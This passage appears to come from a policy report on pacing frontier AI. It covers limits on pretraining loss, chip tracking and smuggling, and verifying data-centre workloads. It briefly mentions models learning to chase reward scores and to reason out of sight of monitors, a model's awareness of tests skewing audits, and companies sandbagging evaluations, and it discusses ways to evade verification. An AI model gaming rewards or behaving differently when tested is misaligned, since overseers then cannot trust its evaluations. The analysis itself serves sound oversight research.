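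Average loss per token can't be compared directly between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 1,000 on a passage. If one company's software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model's average loss is 1.0. If another's divides it into 1,300, the average is 0.77, though the model predicts no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an uncorrected limit would catch Anthropic's models first. Regulators could correct for this by measuring loss per character on a shared text, and several people at OpenAI replied that an adjustment would not be hard.

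### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Kaplan responded for Anthropic by publishing its loss curve. Loss falls from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for the internal model from November. These figures are far lower than OpenAI's, but the two companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit.

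His first objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. He set OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's capability index, with these results:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but the strongest scores 22 points higher than the weakest. For comparison, Anthropic's November internal model scores 6.9 points higher than its best released model. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores lower than o1 and o3. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) concludes that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. A limit of 0.89, for instance, would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

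Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A well-pretrained model can probably do at least a certain amount, and reinforcement learning may then make it much more capable.

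How much capability developers add after pretraining has varied over time. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, finds that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. It suggests that each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would not have detected either change.

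Kaplan's second objection is that a company could raise its loss without making its finished model worse. It could change how the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, shrinks near the end of pretraining. It could also add other goals to the training, or let the format of its test text differ from what the model is used to. Customers never see the loss, so raising it this way wouldn't hurt sales. To lower its capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and Kaplan thinks auditors would catch that lie more easily than a manipulated loss. This argument is weaker for a model used only inside the company, because it has no customers. The company could report a low score from a test that didn't bring out the model's full ability, while its own researchers used the model at full strength.

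Kaplan's remaining objection is that if pretraining stopped improving under the limit, companies would put a smaller model through heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each a set of practice tasks with a scoring rule, and a flaw in one can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the task. The company has linked some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. OpenAI instead fears that stronger pretraining will let models do more of their reasoning out of sight. Kaplan accepts that this is happening, but expects the models that monitor for misbehaviour to improve along with the models they watch. The audit scores he cites in support are hard to interpret because of Fable 5.2's awareness of tests. Neither company has yet shown whether it is safer to push pretraining or reinforcement learning further.

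### Gaming the number and storing up progress

The AI Futures Project's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) assesses a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months. It describes a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model assigns a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, and since −ln(0) is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, despite its abilities. Auditors would notice this trick at once, but to detect subtler versions, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

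It can also be hard to decide what counts as gaming. A company might switch from training its models to predict one token at a time to training them to predict several at once or fill in gaps. It could have good engineering reasons for the change, but the old measure would no longer describe what the model had learned to do.

A limit on loss would also give companies a reason to want worse test scores. Companies normally want high scores, so testers worry that test questions will leak into the training data. Under a limit, a developer that knew the test text could make its model do badly on that text alone, so the test set would still have to stay secret.

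Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang, the progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. Researchers could keep finding better training methods without using them in a large model. At the sixfold yearly rate that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated, six months of work would make training almost two and a half times as efficient. A company that broke the limit, or was released from it, could then catch up quickly, and a rival could steal the methods and use them immediately. Other kinds of pacing also create overhangs. A company that moves compute away from research can move the chips back, and one that delays deployment has a finished model ready to release.

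They still think the proposal would be good, though less so than other pacing proposals. Any delay gains time, and an overhang makes things worse only if the faster progress later outweighs that gain. They also think most egregious gaming would be discovered, and that companies could amend the standard as they learned. Their support depends on having a reasonable third party to adjudicate, which Pachocki's post does not specify. They would support the limit much more strongly if it also covered research on pretraining methods. That rule would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to find out what researchers had learned as well as what they had trained.

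In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute to limits on model capability, partly because nobody has a good way to show that it is safe to resume. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but he would first stop all training until there are agreed rules.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would combine these with embedded evaluators and a waiting period that Amodei has proposed. For a set number of days after training a new frontier model, a company would not use it for capabilities research, which would give testers time to work. The waiting period is useful because it starts when training ends and so does not depend on any test being accurate.

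### What a legal line needs

A company can act on weak evidence, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because it has to justify the decision mainly to itself. A government that blocks a release may have to defend its evidence in court, where the developer's lawyers can challenge the test, the testers' access and the choice of threshold. Other testers must therefore be able to repeat the measurement and get roughly the same result.

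A model's capabilities can be measured only roughly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154 on the capabilities index, with a range of uncertainty from 151.5 to 158.4. Suppose a law sets its limit at 180 and a new model scores 178 with the same margins. Its true score could be anywhere from about 175.5 to 182.4. The company may release the model if the government has to prove that it is over the limit, but not if the company has to prove that it is under. The burden of proof can therefore matter as much as the limit itself, and engineers have no special authority to decide who should bear it.

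Engineers also cannot tell from the scale alone which score is safe. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally* compares the capabilities index to IQ. A rise from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100, because the spacing comes from the statistical model behind the score. Equal drops in loss may not bring equal gains in ability either. Pachocki acknowledges that loss is detached from evaluations that someone could act on, and that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach. A legislator who wants to stop models that help make weapons would need separate evidence of which scores go with that ability. The biology tests address the harm much more directly, but they are slow and noisy, and each covers only one danger.

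Loss, like compute, therefore works best as a first filter. Slower tests for particular dangers should then support any decision to block a release. A filter based on loss alone would miss a dangerous model whose developer had relied on reinforcement learning, so the filter also needs some measure of the finished model.

Companies now do most of the work of setting capability limits. They have useful knowledge and an obvious conflict of interest, though the current proposals do not always favour their authors' companies. Kaplan favours capability scores even though Anthropic leads on its own index and would reach a common limit first. Anthropic would also have been the first to reach an uncorrected limit on loss per token, a flaw that a rival had less reason to notice. An outside body could correct for such problems if it had its own test data and access to unreleased models. It would also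 need the right to show its evidence to a court, which METR did not have for the material that Anthropic redacted from its assessment.

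## Finding and counting AI chips and data centres

A threshold on training compute or a limit on loss works only for training runs the regulator knows about, so inspectors first need to find out how many chips exist and where they are.

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising points at which to check on frontier developers. Algorithms are easy to copy, but fewer than 20 factories can make leading AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Scher and Thiergart wrote that report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Few companies design the chips, too. Epoch AI's *Estimating the Costs of AI Chip Production* attributes over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity to Nvidia's chips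 and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's.

Large clusters also need a lot of electricity. Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If recent trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will have 2 million chips and need 9 gigawatts.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips rather than data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which hold AI chips, and a developer can link several sites to act as one. The chips, however, are made in a small number of factories.

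### From the factory to the data centre

An inventory starts with production records, which show how many chips of each type a factory finished and, if the maker numbers them, which ones. The reliability of these records depends on the verifier's access to the factory. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by the chips' rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The United States has no right to inspect the factories that make Huawei's chips, so a treaty would need to put inspectors there. The treaty could also require tracking of the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart thought this would probably make it possible to prevent covert chip production for years.

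Outsiders lack access to factory records, so they have to work from financial reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses these sources and describes the public data as "fragmented and incomplete". The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's global total for January 2026 was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses a chip's speed as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100.

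Invoices, export licences and customs declarations show who bought a shipment and which country it entered, but the importer named on a customs form may resell the servers. To track resales, Scher and Thiergart propose that operators register each chip and its location with a central regulator, and update the entry whenever the chip changes hands. They thought a government could set up this registry in under a year.

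The regulator can then compare the registry with the production records:

unexplained chips = chips produced − chips registered − chips confirmed destroyed

Small errors in these totals matter because if 3% of 15 million H100-equivalents were unaccounted for, that would be 450,000, about 17 times the 26,000 H100s needed for the 100-day training run worked out earlier. An owner could also report a working chip as scrapped, so someone has to witness its destruction.

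Operators then declare which sites hold the registered chips, and inspectors visit to check a random sample. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips but has secretly moved 100. Inspectors who look for 300 of the declared chips, chosen at random, have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator moved only ten, the chance falls to about 26%, though ten chips are of little use for training a frontier model. Chips can also leave and come back between visits, so Scher and Thiergart would add security cameras and perimeter controls. These inspections can't reveal sites that nobody declared.

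None of these steps requires a new invention. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical inspection can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. But a government then has to let a rival's inspectors into buildings that hold its companies' most valuable secrets. This part of enforcement therefore supports the cost version of the claim about technical means.

### Location checks on the chip

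A chip that could prove its own location would spare everyone some of those visits. Several servers at known places send the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number stored in its hardware. The servers time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance in km ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. From Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, the reply would take at least 45 milliseconds. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip look further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. A fast reply is therefore reliable evidence that the chip is near the server, though it reveals only a rough location.

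The weak point is the chip's cryptographic key, because anyone who extracts it can install it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which will answer location checks on time while the chip is used elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart noted that the H100 already has such a key, but doubted that it would stay secure if a well-resourced state had the chip in its laboratory. In 2024 they estimated that better-protected chips were at least two years away. A secure processor in a tamper-proof case could be added to existing chips once inspectors had found them, but it might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit.

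An owner can also refuse to install the software, or disconnect the chip. The regulator learns nothing from a chip that doesn't report unless the chip is designed to stop working without regular permission. Scher and Thiergart discuss an operating licence that works this way, issued by an international regulator, and note that it might make a chip's location unimportant because the regulator could control the chip anywhere.

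### Searching for undeclared sites

Satellites, heat sensors and electricity records can help to find sites missing from the declarations. How well they work depends mostly on the size of the site. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, and with the household figure used for Colossus, the sizes compare as follows:

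| H100s at one site | Power | Equivalent households | Why this size matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 70 MW | 58,000 | Scher and Thiergart think a search might work above this size |
| 26,000 | 36 MW | 30,000 | The earlier example of a 100-day training run |
| 4,300 | 6 MW | 5,000 | The same run after a year of sixfold efficiency gains |
| 720 | 1 MW | 840 | The same run after two years |

Satellite images are most useful while a site is under construction, when substations, cooling equipment and new power lines are visible. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI combines these images with building permits and other local records to map American data centres, along with their owners, costs and power. Much of the evidence for what a large building is for comes from the permits, which a government hiding a site would not publish.

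Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so thermal sensing and power grid analysis both depend on distinguishing the same 36 megawatts from other industry. A large aluminium smelter draws several hundred megawatts, and a cluster of 26,000 chips next to one would add a tenth or less to its load. A site with its own power station might not appear in grid records at all. Plan A, the proposal mentioned earlier for an agreement between the United States and China, describes a hypothetical covert Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam.

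Procurement records can reveal much smaller sites. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* recounts a Bloomberg investigation of projects in Xinjiang and Qinghai, where permit documents named the restricted chips that operators planned to use. The average is about 2,900 chips per site, or roughly 4 megawatts, far below the size at which Scher and Thiergart expect a general search to work. But the documents don't show whether the chips were delivered. The operators also had no reason to hide the chips from the Chinese officials they were writing to, so a secret state project would leave fewer records.

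Scher and Thiergart don't want to rely on searches for secret data centres. They think AI chips would be too easy to hide among other computers, though an insider might report a secret site.

### Export controls as a live test

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the main designer of these chips, cooperates with BIS, and BIS can prosecute sellers.

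Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers still took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting alone account for nearly 300,000, which is close to the low end of the range. The range is about 2% to 11% of the world total of 15 million.

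*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the nonprofit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace three likely routes for AI chips into China. Universities acquired some chips, others passed through Southeast Asian countries, and the third route involved a $4.6 billion importer whose ownership Kondi mapped. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, describes individual deals. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million.

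Investigators reconstructed these routes from sales and customs data, but mostly after the chips had moved. Kondi attributes the leaks to gaps in enforcement and in coordination between jurisdictions. Location checks might have alerted investigators sooner, but someone would still have had to act in the country where the chips were.

Estimates of how much AI computing power China now has remain rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A ChinaTalk colleague worked backwards from the computing that China's AI industry seemed to need and got 2.8 million. The agreement adds only limited confidence, because the second author admits to a good deal of guessing and the first warns that the estimate is highly variable.

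A Chinese company can also rent chips that never enter China. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave this computing out, and until recently the export rules did not stop it. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for certain American-owned buyers. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries.

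Chip tracking helps little with this rule. Location data can correctly show that a chip is in Malaysia while a Chinese company trains a model on it. Officials need contracts, company registers and payment records to find out who the customer is and who owns it. ChinaTalk's first article recommends a "Know Your Customer" scheme for cloud providers, similar to banks' identity checks. IFP, another American think tank, wants BIS to track sales of American chips and the intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute without other countries' help.

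### How much Plan A assumes could stay hidden

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out Plan A in full. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides could audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the plan, says the project expects 98.5% of existing chips to be found, partly through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer.

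The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side competently. The range is an 80% interval, so there is some chance of a larger share. The 98.5% figure is close to the pessimistic end of the range.

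Astral Codex Ten also says that the United States could be confident of knowing where at least 98.5% of China's own chips are. This does not follow, because the supplement's range is a share of the world's compute. If China had 2.7 million of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, or 18%, hiding 1.4% of the world total would mean hiding nearly 8% of its own. The United States would then know the location of about 92% of China's chips.

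Past smuggling, at 2% to 11% of the world total, also exceeds Plan A's estimate of the share that would stay hidden. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many smuggled chips probably sit in commercial data centres that China would declare under an agreement, and the plan's controls would be far stricter than today's. But the smuggling estimate shows how incomplete sales records can be, and tracing existing chips depends on those records. A day after the plan came out, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A*, a post on further research, that the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remained substantially uncertain.

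Even a small share of the world's AI chips provides a lot of computing power. The plan's median estimate for a covert project was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detecting it. That many chips could repeat the 100-day training run in under two days. The plan treats this as a smaller threat than it sounds because it compares the covert project with everyone else. It projects around 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the start of 2029. It would also raise capabilities mainly by adding compute, which the covert project can't copy, and limit improvements in algorithms, which it can. Astral Codex Ten reports the planners' estimate that the hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This defence depends on the monitored companies continuing to advance. Under a full pause they would stand still while the covert project caught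 up, so the absolute number of hidden chips would matter much more.

### Smaller and more scattered clusters

Efficiency gains in training shrink the cluster that inspectors need to find, as the table above shows, and so do better chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 a year. Two years at that rate would cut the power demand of the smallest site in the table from 1 megawatt to about 0.6.

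A cheat can also divide the work among several sites. Ordinarily the chips in a training run exchange updates constantly, over very fast connections inside one building. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while and then shares a combined update. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, the update is about a terabyte. A 10-gigabit connection, which a business can buy from a telecoms company, would carry it in 13 minutes. If the sites share updates every few hours, the delay is small, though training this way may produce a worse model for the same compute. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained as 20 parallel copies that shared heavily compressed updates, but it is far below frontier scale.

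If the method worked without losses, nine sites the size of the average Chinese project in the Bloomberg investigation could do the work of the 26,000-chip cluster, each drawing about 4 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart mention 5,000 chips as a size that might need monitoring for this reason. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of their report from 2026, adds that watching only the large data centres would encourage cheats to spread out. Chip tracking is harder to evade this way, because 26,000 missing chips leave the same gap in the inventory wherever their owner puts them.

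### MIRI's draft agreement

A year after the Scher and Thiergart report, MIRI researchers drafted a treaty based on chip tracking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would cover a new model trained with as many operations as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24.

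The draft would also prohibit keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. In 2025 that many H100s cost about $500,000. At the chip speed assumed earlier, they would reach 10^22 operations in about 18 days and 10^24 in five years. The cap makes it impractical to break the ban with one small cluster, but such a cluster could still carry out unapproved training runs in the monitored range. It would need only about 22 kilowatts, as much as 19 households, so satellites are unlikely to detect it. Inspectors would depend on the inventory or on someone reporting the cluster.

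Scher and colleagues would track existing chips as well as new ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. World computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so at that rate roughly 70% of it is less than a year old. If only new chips were tracked, the untracked ones would fall to 9% of the total after two years, but they would still include all 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026, apart from those that had broken down. Scher and colleagues would search for existing chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence agencies and inspections of suspected sites. They don't think voluntary registration would be enough, since each side would assume that the other was hiding chips.

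Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After two years, 16 chips could train a model in about 200 days that is as capable as one that would have taken them five years at the start. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, they would need about 50 days. If this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to train such models. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI models more capable. They concede that this ban is controversial and that such bans are normally a bad idea. To enforce it, governments would have to keep track of thousands or tens of thousands of researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

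## Checking what known data centres are running

Chip tracking can help inspectors find a data centre, but it reveals little about what the chips inside are doing. A company could declare every chip and report that all of them are answering customers' questions, when in fact a quarter of them are training a new model. The chip count would match the declaration, and the building would look the same from outside.

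An auditor could check what a data centre is running by reading the company's code and logs. That may be acceptable within one country, and Anthropic has already agreed to embedded evaluators. A company is unlikely to give a rival government the same access, because the files would reveal its training methods, its customers' conversations and its model weights, which anyone with a copy could run. The verifier therefore has to confirm a narrow claim, such as that a cluster did only inference in March, while learning almost nothing else.

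*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, separates the checks needed for declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, the verifier has to confirm that the company produced its models and outputs as it claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rule requires. For undeclared uses, the verifier has to account for all the capacity in known data centres and make sure that there are no hidden ones. Chip tracking helps only with hidden data centres. In a known data centre, checking the declared work is not enough, because a company could describe every job on its list truthfully and leave one off.

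### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers. They consider only rules on large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip ran | Neither side may trust the chip's maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
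| Network taps | Copies of data passing between chips, to compare with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Estimates of total compute from power meters and similar devices, to compare with declared work | Probably needs a separate trusted cluster for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many staff are involved and how loyal they are |
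| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Other countries can't easily confirm it |

Several imperfect layers can add up to strong evidence. If three layers each had a 60% chance of exposing a violation and failed independently, at least one would expose it 94% of the time. But the layers are not fully independent, because taps and sensors both depend on guards to keep intruders away from the equipment. A cheat who corrupted the guards could defeat both.

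Governments could start using the layers that rely on people, such as interviews and whistleblowers, with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers improve them substantially. They based these judgements on published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, since nobody had yet built a full system to test.

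### One system from end to end

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya at MIRI, traces a single request through a complete verification design. Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which the prover and the verifier are rival states with the best hackers in the world, and each colludes with all of its own companies.

Neither side in this case will trust a chip the other made, and Cankaya advises against designing one that both would trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing how it treats the silicon, without altering the layout, and that the change is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. In Cankaya's design, each side relies on its own computers and checks them against the other's. The only parts both sides must trust are simple enough to inspect, such as an optical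 splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that a signal in one continues down both.

The system depends on hashes, which are short numbers that a computer calculates from files. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file or create a second file with the same hash. A company that hands over a file's hash therefore commits itself to the contents without revealing them.

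Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot running in a monitored data centre. The question and the answer travel over the same network link to and from a group of servers. A network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, turns the data into hashes without interpreting it. The tap sends the hashes to the verifier over a fibre, and a splitter on that fibre gives the company an exact copy of what the verifier receives. The company calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap is sending nothing else. Its equipment also re-sends the signal at altered times, in case the timing contains a hidden message. The company keeps the original data and writes a manifest, a list of the work it says each group of hashes represents.

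At any later date, the verifier can pick some hashes at random and challenge the company to explain them. The company then supplies the original data to a sealed environment inside the same data centre, a few racks of computers whose only outside connections are controlled by both sides. These computers confirm that the data match the hashes, run the declared model on the customer's question, compare the result with the recorded answer, and check whether the work complied with the rules.

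At least three separate sets of computers do the checking, one trusted by the company, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All of them must agree before any result leaves the environment. If they find no problem, the verifier might receive only the hashes it asked about, and the customer's question never leaves the building.

Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, which both sides may distrust. Cankaya proposes that a small, trusted computer give the question to the fast chips but withhold the recorded answer. A compromised chip then can't copy the answer, so it has to do the calculation.

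If the company can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the challenge. If a re-run gives a different answer, or the three sets of computers disagree, the two sides would have to investigate whether the company lied about the work or something malfunctioned. The verifier could also cause faults on purpose to send itself information, because each fault can convey one bit, a yes or no. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

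### Getting the same answer twice

An honest company needs its re-run to match the original, but AI chips don't always produce identical results. They round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice gets 100, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A large model does trillions of such additions, and a small difference can eventually change a word in its answer.

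Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce these rounding decisions. The company has to record which chips, weights and software it used, how it divided the work among the chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya demonstrated the method on a model with about 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

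### Information that avoids the taps

A company could try to send information out of the building without using the network, for example through radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is much more practical to hold such leaks below a few thousand bits per second than to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, sending out a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years. That rate is also too slow for a company to secretly share updates between sites in an ordinary training run.

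The same rate is far too fast to protect the company's secrets from the verifier. A page describing a new training method might contain 2,000 characters and take 16 seconds to send. The sealed environment therefore needs much stricter protection than the rest of the data centre, which is one reason Cankaya wants it to be small.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap that would also remove hidden messages from the timing and formatting of network traffic. The proposal covers traffic between a data centre and the outside world, mainly the answers that models send to external customers. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

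### How many records to check

Re-running everything would require a second data centre, but the verifier can catch most large violations by checking a small random sample. If the verifier checks a share *s* of all records, each illicit record has a 1 − *s* chance of escaping. With *k* illicit records, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − s)^k

A verifier that samples one record in 1,000 has a 99% chance of catching a company with 5,000 illicit records and a 39% chance of catching one with 500. To have a 95% chance of catching the company with 500, the verifier would have to sample about six records in 1,000.

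Cankaya uses the same formula for a fixed number of checks. If one record in 1,000 is illicit, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. Checking a large data centre therefore takes no more computing than checking a small one. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 AI chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, so 3,000 checks would cover one request in nearly 6 million.

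A tenth of a percent of a fleet that size is still 200 chips' worth of computing, if every request takes the same amount of work. But a cheat who needs months has to get through many rounds of checks. After 100 days the verifier would have made 300,000 checks, enough for a 95% chance of finding a violation that made up only one record in 100,000, or the work of two chips.

These figures assume that an illicit record always fails when the verifier checks it. If the sealed environment detected only one in ten of the illicit records it checked, a company with 5,000 of them would face the same 39% risk of being caught as a company with 500 would if every check were accurate. Sampling also can't find work that left no record, so the taps have to capture everything that leaves the servers.

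A verifier doesn't need to catch every violation to deter cheating. Cankaya borrows a condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied covert adversaries, opponents who will cheat but want to avoid being caught. Cheating does not pay if

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If the chance of detection is 39%, the penalty must be more than about two and a half times the gain from cheating to deter it. At 99%, the penalty need only be slightly larger than the gain. The sampling rate affects only the chance of detection, while the penalty depends on how other governments respond. It may be low if the cheat can pass the evidence off as a false alarm. A state that expects a decisive military advantage from a covert model may not be deterred by any likely penalty.

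### Chips that report on themselves

Checking would be simpler if the chips recorded their own work. Some can already do part of this through confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it and lets the chip sign a statement identifying its software. Cloud providers use this feature of Nvidia's H100 to assure customers that other users of the same machine can't read their data.

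The weakness is that the verifier has to trust the chip's maker, because the chip's signature depends on a secret key that the manufacturer put in it. China would have to trust Nvidia, and the United States would have to trust Huawei. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that existing systems offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. They are also unsuitable for training or running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

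Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that researchers repeatedly found security flaws in SGX, an earlier Intel technology that isolates data inside ordinary processors. Ansari also considers chips that count their own operations. Nvidia's chips already have counters, but engineers designed them for finding bugs, and the chip's owner can access them through its built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

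### Replaying parts of a training run

Checking a training run is harder than checking an answer. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original and might not produce the same model. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two runs that follow the same procedure from different random starting weights can produce different, equally valid models.

In proof-of-learning, the developer saves the weights at intervals and records which batches of training data it used between them. The verifier picks an interval, loads the weights saved at its start, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next saved weights. If a developer divides its run into 1,000 intervals and falsifies a tenth of them, a verifier who replays 30 at random uses about 3% of the original compute and has a 96% chance of selecting at least one false interval.

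*OVIG* (2026) finds that replaying intervals of training gives more direct evidence than testing the finished model, which can't establish how the developer trained it. But exact replay is difficult on systems tuned for speed, and making training reproducible can slow it down. Correctly replaying a sequence of intervals also doesn't prove that the developer's data are honest. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a replay as an open research problem.

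*SciCheck* statistically compares the record with what a genuine run would probably produce. The two don't have to match exactly, but someone has to decide how unusual a record can be before it is rejected. A stricter cutoff will catch more cheats but also reject more honest developers.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a sealed environment. These mathematical proofs let anyone check that a calculation gave a particular result without seeing the private numbers that went into it. A company could use one to prove that an answer came from an approved model without showing anyone the weights.

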